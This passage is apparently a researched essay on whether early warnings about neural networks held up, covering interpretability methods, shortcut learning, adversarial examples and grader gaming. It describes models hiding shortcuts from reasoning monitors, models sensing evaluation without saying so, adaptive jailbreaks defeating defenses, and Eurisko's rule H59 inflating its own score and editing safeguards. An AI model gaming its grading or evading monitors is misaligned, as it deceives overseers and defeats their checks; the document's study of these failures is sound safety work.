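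An autoencoder's copy of a network's activations leaves out a lot, however. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the original activations with this copy at one point in a language model made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Autoencoders can also find describable features in networks with random weights, so finding such a feature doesn't prove that the network learned it.

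Circuit tracing (Anthropic, 2025) identifies features and then maps how they affect one another. In a companion study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This explains one answer, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

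In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had come to doubt ambitious reverse engineering and had turned to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

### The return to single neurons

Other researchers returned to neurons and found them easier to interpret than the field had believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that tracing a model's behavior takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, so researchers can do it without training a second network.

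In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Some functions that look unrelated developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the tools made functions seem unrelated. A neuron for the Titanic often activated before the word "boat", but the tool examined only the preceding text.

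Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on choices, such as how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgments. It reports that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. With the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron.

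In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and used its description to predict the missing activations token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, these predictions repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. They also report that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains why neurons looked harder to interpret than they are. Researchers had mostly examined what activates a neuron, but its effect on the model is simpler. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs have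 nothing in common except the answer, and an automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions. They read the contributions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's later effect by averaging over many positions in text. The readings are approximate because some positions add a lot of noise to the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, where they also describe an improved version of the method that mostly discards those positions.

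Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as the early prediction of graceful degradation implies. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This is close to Smolensky's view that many units together represent something and each contributes a meaningful part. The strong claim that single units mean nothing is wrong for most neurons in the models these groups studied.

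The claim may be closer to the truth for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compressed, overlapping codes there but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Directions in the residual stream can also be misleading. Researchers often "steer" a model by adding a chosen list of numbers (a direction) to its activations, and they tend to assume that each direction stands for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found two directions that each steered toward a different task, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated one.

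*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that readable neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors someone had deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

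### Explaining a whole network

Knowing what each part stands for is not the same as having a compact account of the whole. Researchers have produced such accounts for very small networks. In 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. The network converts each number into an angle, using a multiple w of 2π/113, and combines the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

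cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then favors the answer c with the largest value of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. It adds up these cosines for several values of w, and the correct answer has the highest total.

If-then rules about ranges of inputs would have been useless here. A few lines of trigonometry describe the network, while describing it without them would take a table of 12,769 sums (113 × 113). This supports Thrun, who listed the limited language of his rules as a weakness. It also supports McCloskey, because the network added correctly before anyone could explain how, and researchers had to analyze it to find the explanation.

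Nobody has a similar account of a large language model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining models' mechanisms, toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult to produce. Goodfire's results came out only weeks before the update and could still revive the goal, but they concern what parts of a model mean, which doesn't explain how those parts work together. Thrun's doubt about compact descriptions has therefore persisted, although nobody has proved that one can't exist.

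McCloskey's claim has also persisted. A network's performance can't refute it, because it concerns what counts as an explanation. Language models now write fluent English, but linguists still can't read a theory of English from their weights. The 1988 sonar network had three hidden units to examine, so the gap between building a working system and explaining it was much smaller then.

### Turning activations into text

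Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction more accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

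Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to look for problems. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings. In a separate benchmark, AI agents given the descriptions were better than other agents at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

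Training rewards only the reconstruction, so nothing directly requires a description to be true or even readable. A description could contain a false detail that does little harm to the reconstruction, or that both copies have come to use as a code for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but Anthropic doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be its main line of defense. They also serve a different purpose from circuit tracing. For instance, they can show that a model has information about a user's occupation, but not how the model inferred or used it.

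There may be a limit to how much of a model's processing anyone can put into words. According to *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of May and June*, the research that introduced the Jacobian lens found that models carry out multi-step reasoning with a small set of concepts that can be expressed in words, and that other processing is more automatic.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like a simpler way to understand them. This text affects what the model does next. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. When a problem takes more steps than a network can perform internally, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a person can read.

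A model's account of its own reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, or describe a method the model didn't use. Lindsey's group traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time.

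Training could make written reasoning even less informative. Suppose a developer penalized a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, such as looking up an answer instead of working it out. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it, and training would reward both. In the second case, someone who monitored only the reasoning would overestimate the improvement.

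The text may also become less informative without such a penalty, because a more capable model can do more before it has to write anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning has let people partly follow how large models reach their answers, which no early network allowed, but these two comparisons suggest that it is becoming less revealing. Lindsey cites both findings as reasons to develop monitors that examine activations directly.

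### Whether scale made networks harder to read

The most direct evidence on scale comes from an experiment that applied the same test to models of many sizes. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models need for each token. The test kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, or "dense", models, which don't divide their neurons among experts:

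| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A smaller share means that a larger model's activity is more selective, which helps someone looking for the few neurons behind a particular behavior. The number of neurons matters more for a complete account. Even if every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, describing the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 2.9 million words, and those descriptions would not explain how the neurons interact.

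Size seems to have had much less effect on whether a single neuron is readable. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The last layer of the original classifier, from the 2010s, had almost no readable neurons. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Much of the opacity that researchers had blamed on the nature of neural networks therefore came from one network's design and from weak tools.

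These studies include no comparison this clean for language models. The low figures from 2023 and the high ones from 2026 come from different models, tools and definitions, so they can't be used to show that larger size made neurons more readable. The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more readable than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router sends each expert similar tokens. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, and they plan a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

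## The claim that networks learn accidental cues

A network whose workings nobody can interpret may give right answers for the wrong reason, as ALVINN did when it steered by the ditch beside a dirt road. The ditch was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the network is meant to learn. Early researchers claimed that networks would learn whatever shortcuts were in their data, and that nobody would notice until conditions changed.

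The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis, 2020) gives the simple example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but when the shapes swapped corners, it classified them by position. Both position and shape predicted the correct label in the training data, so nothing in training favored shape.

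### How a shortcut differs from overfitting and noise

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph contains a tank, and half of its 1,000 training photographs do. The photographer took most of the tank pictures on sunny days and most of the others on cloudy days, so brightness gives the right label for 950 of them. Shape gives the right label for only 900, because trees hide some tanks and some rocks look like tanks. If the two cues err independently, the photographs divide up like this:

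| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness right | 855 | 95 |
| Brightness wrong | 45 | 5 |

The cues disagree on 140 photographs, and brightness is right on 95 of them. Even a network that has learned both cues perfectly therefore makes the fewest errors by following brightness whenever they disagree. It then classifies 95% of the training photographs correctly, and about 95% of held-out photographs by the same photographer. In photographs from places where tanks are out in all weathers, brightness is right only half the time, so the network's accuracy falls to 50%. A network that used only shape would score 90% on both kinds of photographs.

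An ordinary test on held-out photographs would expose overfitting, because a network that had merely memorized the 1,000 training photographs would score 100% on those and about 50% on the held-out ones. Such a test can't expose a shortcut if its photographs come from the same source, because the cue works on them too. Training on more photographs from that source would only reinforce the cue. Random noise, such as film grain, isn't correlated with either answer, so a network gains nothing in the long run by relying on it, and its effects tend to average out over many examples.

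More varied data can remove the shortcut. If a fraction v of the training photographs comes from places where weather and tanks are unrelated, brightness gives the right answer for a fraction 0.95 − 0.45v of the whole set. Shape gives the right answer for 0.90, so the network does better by following shape once v exceeds 1/9. If the tanks were better hidden and shape was right only 70% of the time, v would have to exceed 5/9. The amount of variety required therefore depends on how hard the intended task is.

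### The tank story

This example is modeled on the best-known story about neural networks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army trained a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set from the same woods. Someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. Hubert, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, and his brother concluded that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture and even "socialization" to generalize as people do.

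The event probably never happened. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on which photographs were sunny. The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book published the same year without using that word, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

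The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had checked. Branwen suspects that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who were interested in removing differences in overall brightness before classifying a photograph. If they did, their system could hardly have failed this way. Kanal remembered the project as a success, and the Army classified the final reports, which may have kept the researchers from correcting the rumor.

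Minsky told a better-attested story in a video from 2011. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of network, to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one group had single whole notes in a bottom corner, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and confirmed that the machine had used this difference. The account is firsthand and includes a specific check, but it is still one man's memory of something that happened decades earlier.

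The tank story describes an event that did not happen, so it isn't evidence for the warning. The reasoning about brightness and shape still supports the warning, because it applies to any data in which an accidental cue is more reliable than the intended one. The story is weak as a prediction because it gives no rate. The statement that networks may learn accidental cues would be true even if only one network in a million did.

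The Dreyfus brothers' conclusion is bolder and can be tested. Branwen cites a 2017 test in which Henderson and Rothe covered parts of a photograph of a tank and recorded the effect on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million weights. Covering the tank's treads affected the output, while covering the sky made little difference. VGG-16 therefore used the part of the picture that people would consider important, despite having no human upbringing and little resemblance to a brain. One photograph proves little about networks in general, but it shows that a network can do this without socialization.

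### Grass and guardrails

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, published the same year as the Dreyfus article, Pomerleau (1992) documented a case in a network he had built, ALVINN. He trained it on a stretch of highway less than two miles long, with grass all along the left side. The grass appeared as a dark patch in the upper left corner of the camera image. The farther left the van was, the larger the patch became, so its size indicated how sharply to steer right. The trained network had large weights from the upper corners of the image and made little use of the center and bottom.

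Pomerleau then tested the network on images in which a guardrail replaced the grass. The average steering error more than doubled, and he judged that the van would have driven off the road.

He first tried adding random noise to every pixel during training, a common remedy for poor generalization. In another laboratory, the same remedy had cut a network's errors in classifying waves from 17% to 0.5%. On the highway images, it made steering worse at every noise level he tried. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network came to depend on the grass even more.

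Adding "structured noise" to the training images worked. The program altered one connected region, usually near an upper corner, in three of every four presentations of a training image. It either inserted a new shape, as if a car or guardrail had appeared, or changed the brightness of an existing one, so the corners no longer reliably indicated how to steer. After this training, the error on the 32 guardrail images was about the same as on the full test set of 180.

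Pomerleau could do this because he already knew which cue was misleading and assumed that irrelevant objects mostly appear at the edges of the scene. The method would have helped less with a misleading cue that he had not thought of and that appeared in the middle of the road.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The most cited case from the 1990s comes from *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which compared eight methods, including a neural network, for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained each method on 9,847 cases and tested it on the other 4,352.

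Seven of the eight methods could pick out the safest 10% of the test patients, about 435 people, and at most about two of those had died. But everyone in the data had received hospital care. Cooper and colleagues stated that using the predictions to send people home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning program that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose intensive care cut their risk from 25% to 8%. The data would show only the 8% risk, and a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would expose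 them to the 25% risk. Testing on held-out patients couldn't reveal the problem because those patients had received the same care.

The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers considered them too risky for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single weight, which they could change. They could have corrected this error in the neural networks too, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they were worried because they couldn't tell which other errors the networks contained.

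The evidence that the networks had learned the asthma pattern is indirect. Caruana and colleagues inferred it from the rule learner, which had learned the pattern, and wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it too. Caruana's 2017 slides say "probably". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the rule learner at the time, but the two sample rules it gives concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure, not asthma.

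The pattern in the data is well established, since Caruana's group found it again when they trained a new, readable model on the same patients. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's researchers missed such patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule learner produced no rules about them.

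The rule learner and logistic regression made the same mistake, so it was not peculiar to neural networks. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira had argued in 1994, in an online discussion that Branwen quotes, that poor data mislead any model that learns from them. The main difference with neural networks was that nobody could find the mistake by reading the weights. More varied data was not an option because collecting it would have required randomly assigning seriously ill people to home treatment, which Cooper and colleagues called unethical.

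### The same failure in networks with millions of weights

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a deep network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other did, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognizing the hospital system. Networks could do this almost perfectly, for example from a metal marker in the image. The pneumonia detector did markedly worse on X-rays from a third system.

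The following year, McCoy and colleagues found a shortcut in language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that used only words from the first usually followed from it. The models therefore tended to accept that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". BERT did well on an ordinary held-out test but was wrong nearly every time on many kinds of sentence pair that broke the pattern. Adding similar pairs to the training data removed most of these errors.

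These studies showed that larger networks still learned shortcuts, and that training on suitable examples could remove a known shortcut. They did not settle whether networks with more weights rely less on shortcuts.

### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) addressed this with 194 CLIP-type models, which match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and learned from 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

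In one of their tests, CelebA, a model must tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Few of the men do, so gender is a shortcut. Another test, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Each picture shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup truck. The background is a city or the country, and the second object is a city or country one, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on whichever of the eight combinations it handles worst, so a model that recognizes cars by their surroundings scores badly, even if it does well on sedans beside traffic lights.

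The table gives the correlation between each property of the models and their scores. A value of 1 means that ranking the models by the property puts them in the same order as ranking them by score, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Property | Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | One shortcut (CelebA) | Two shortcuts (UrbanCars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
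| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have more training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size differed. The larger model was more accurate on ordinary photographs in 25. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. In one family trained on the same 10 billion captioned images, the smallest model scored 82.4%, the next 34.4% and the largest 50.4%. Guessing between two kinds of car would score 50%, so the middle model was systematically wrong on its worst combination.

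A breakdown by type of picture suggests a reason. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both contradicted it. The correlations between the amount of training data and accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Extra weights thus seem to help a model use the surroundings, which is an advantage unless the surroundings are misleading.

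The evidence that size does not solve the problem is stronger than the evidence that size makes it worse. A model can score low on one combination because it generally favors "city car" or "country car", whatever the background. The results also depend on the wording of the text that the models match with each picture. With another set of phrases, the correlation between size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. The largest of these models is also small compared with today's leading systems.

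The effect of data quality is less clear than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. On UrbanCars, models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to curation alone, but the two groups of models may also differ in design. They also report results for filtered and unfiltered sets of about a billion images from the same source. Models trained on either set averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but filtering raised the average on CelebA, which has a single shortcut, from 52.7% to 81.1%.

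A plausible explanation is that a larger collection contains more exceptions, such as pickup trucks on city streets, which have the same effect as the varied photographs in the tank example. Filtering out poor captions doesn't necessarily add exceptions.

Models that answer questions about images in full sentences also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading associations and found that even the leading ones often followed the association. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped models resist associations absent from those examples, which goes further than Pomerleau's remedy for one known cue, but it lowered their overall performance. One possible reason is that surroundings are usually informative, so a model that learns to rely on them less loses useful evidence on ordinary pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations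 in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still described a related error, in which a model reports an absent object because it usually appears against the kind of background shown.

### Sentence patterns in language models

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models also learn shortcuts from text, relying on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. If most training questions with a certain structure are about geography, a model may treat another question with that structure as a geography question even when its words are about something else, and do worse on it. The study also showed that people can exploit this reliance to get models to comply with requests they should refuse.

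The study's results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are less certain than the rest because outsiders can't confirm that those models were trained on the data containing the pattern. The study also did not cover models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models might answer based on what a question means, or they might follow the same pattern at greater length.

The *Chunky Post-Training* experiment is still the cleanest comparison by size. In it, Tülu 3 models of every size picked up accidental habits from their fine-tuning data. These models have up to 405 billion weights, far more than the models in the CLIP study, but they belong to a single family, and the habits were more about style than wrong answers.

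The claim therefore still holds for models that combine images and text. Models with more weights were not reliably less dependent on misleading surroundings, but training on more data was associated with less dependence. Language models also still learn accidental cues, but it is undecided whether larger ones do so less.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Branwen accepts that biased data can mislead networks but thinks the tank story exaggerates how serious and common the problem is. Modern image collections come from many photographers and places and cover many categories, so a cue that works for one category tends to fail for others. Developers also brighten, crop and recolor training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor cue. If a network did learn to rely on the weather, a map of the pixels that influence its answer would probably reveal it.

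Bias seldom makes a classifier useless. Torralba and Efros found in 2011 that a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one collection of photographs to another. The loss was large, but the detector had clearly learned something about cars. Branwen argues that if total failures were common, people would cite real ones instead of repeating a fiction.

Networks do sometimes learn accidental cues, and Branwen lists several real cases. Thomas Dietterich's group photographed insects of 54 classes in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in a different pattern each day, and the resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate. A map of influential pixels showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. In a contest to identify fish, networks could predict the species from the boat in the picture. Researchers caught both mistakes, which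 fits Branwen's view that such errors usually come to light, although knowing the tank story did not keep Dietterich from making his.

Jacobsen and colleagues take the opposite view, that failures through shortcuts "are the norm, not the exception". They argue that a model always bases its decision on part of the available information, and nothing in training favors the part that people have in mind. This explains why shortcuts are common, but not how much harm they do. For instance, a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion often means that a dermatologist was worried. A classifier that uses the ruler may be more accurate in a clinic where doctors measure worrying lesions, and less accurate elsewhere.

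The CLIP results are relevant to this disagreement because they measure the harm. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on ordinary photographs, but 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. A developer who compared them only on ordinary photographs couldn't tell which one depended on the background. Random brightening doesn't help here, because the link between pickup trucks and the countryside is real and appears in photographs from many sources. The link between asthma and survival is also real and appears in data from many sources.

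Branwen is therefore right that a modern network is unlikely to mistake the weather for a tank and that total failure is rare. The argument is weaker for cues that are reliable nearly everywhere and fail only in unusual cases, because even varied data contain few exceptions. Branwen also expects biased systems to correct themselves, because their errors provide new training examples. That works only if someone records the errors, and in the pneumonia project the new examples would have been patients who died at home. Branwen worries more about a system trained toward the wrong goal, such as one that exploits flaws in its grading, because no amount of representative data would correct that.

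## Failures the early researchers did not name

Early researchers' published warnings could all have been right and still have missed the failures that matter most now. Checking this requires looking for a description from before 2000 of each failure seen in current systems. Four failures stand out: models change their answers when an input is altered in tiny, deliberately chosen ways, game their graders, flatter users, and follow instructions hidden in material they read. Where nobody described a failure in time, it also matters whether anyone could have. Networks in 1995 already had some of these failures, but others depend on abilities that no network had then, such as following written instructions.

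### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognized correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network give a particular wrong label. The changes averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, but AlexNet labeled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

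Random changes to an image do much less harm than changes chosen to cause errors. When random noise was so strong that people could hardly read the handwritten digits, 51% of the answers were still right, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong left none right. The chosen changes also worked on other networks. Those designed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it.

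Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in a very irregular function. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple sums. Suppose an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the unit's total in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total grows by

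ε × m × n.

If an image has 10,000 pixels and the weights average 0.1 in size, changing each pixel by 1% of the brightness range moves the total by only about 0.001 per pixel (0.01 × 0.1). When every change pushes the total up, together they add 10. A total of −5, which means "yes" with 0.7% probability, becomes +5, or 99.3%. If the changes had random directions, they would mostly cancel and move the total by about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000).

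The early argument for graceful degradation assumed that errors are random. A network tolerates many small random errors because they cancel, but an attacker can choose small errors that don't. This vulnerability follows from the same arithmetic once the assumption of randomness is dropped.

In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation can find the harmful direction:

change to each input = ε × sign of the rate at which the error rises with that input.

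Goodfellow and colleagues used this formula to change a large photograph classifier's answer by altering pixels by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also tried it on logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. Their model had one weight for each of 784 pixels and told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Altering the pixels by a quarter of the brightness range left the digits easy to read but raised the error rate to 99%.

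Researchers could have fitted that model in 1995. The smaller of the two digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues compared had about 89,000 weights, fewer than the largest network that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2000. Low resolution may have made the problem somewhat harder to notice, since the same 1% change on ALVINN's 960 pixels would move the total in the example by less than 1. But the digit experiments show that a modest increase in ε makes up for low resolution.

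Work on network inversion nearly led to the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy's group found them by searching for inputs in much the same way, but started from a real picture and stayed as close to it as possible. The geometric explanation that accompanied inversion placed the danger far from the training examples, so it did not predict adversarial examples, which lie very close to familiar images.

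Early researchers also had little reason to look for pixel changes chosen to do the most harm. They worried about fog, glare and poor handwriting, which occur without an attacker. Security researchers routinely assume an attacker, but few of them worked on neural networks.

### Robustness since 2014

The natural remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns the right answers to adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged a digit-recognition network's layers from 240 to 1,600 units and used this method to cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The sum above shows why training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. Networks whose units respond only to inputs near a stored center resisted adversarial examples better. They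 had also been better at rejecting meaningless shapes in the 1990s, but they are harder to train.

Progress on photographs has been slow. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained image classifiers on adversarial examples at several scales, and the best classified 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%. From fitted curves, they projected that robustness would rise slowly with computation and level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some of the strongest attacks change what a small picture shows. Scale improves robustness much less than it improves ordinary accuracy, and mainly when developers train against attacks.

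For language models, the attacker changes words instead of pixels, often to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that its o1 models resisted many such attacks better when they reasoned for longer, though some attacks still worked. That October, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The problem Szegedy's group found has therefore persisted through a very large increase in scale, although reasoning offers a defense that image classifiers lacked.

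### Grader gaming and its precedents

Branwen worried more about a system that exploits flaws in its own grading. ALVINN's training images contained grass regardless of what the network did, so the network could only use the grass or ignore it. A system that acts and receives a score for the outcome produces part of its own training data. It can discover ways to score that no one built in, including ways to interfere with the scoring itself.

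Eurisko, a Stanford program of the early 1980s, stored its knowledge as concepts and rules rather than in a neural network, and its rules could write or edit other rules. Each concept or rule had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat reported that H59, one of the first rules the program wrote, quickly reached 999. He could not see why it scored so high until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

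Lenat recognized this as a general problem, a "generic type of finessing" of the program's evaluation mechanism. It was hard to stop because the rules could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he made a small part of the code impossible for them to edit.

In other settings, the same search for loopholes counted as a success. In 1981 Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament, although nobody on the project had played the game before. The organizers' rule changes then removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages, but Eurisko found others and won again in 1982. Lenat wanted to win, so this was not a failure. Whether an exploit is a failure depends on how well the score matches what the designer wants, which an observer cannot judge from the program's behavior alone.

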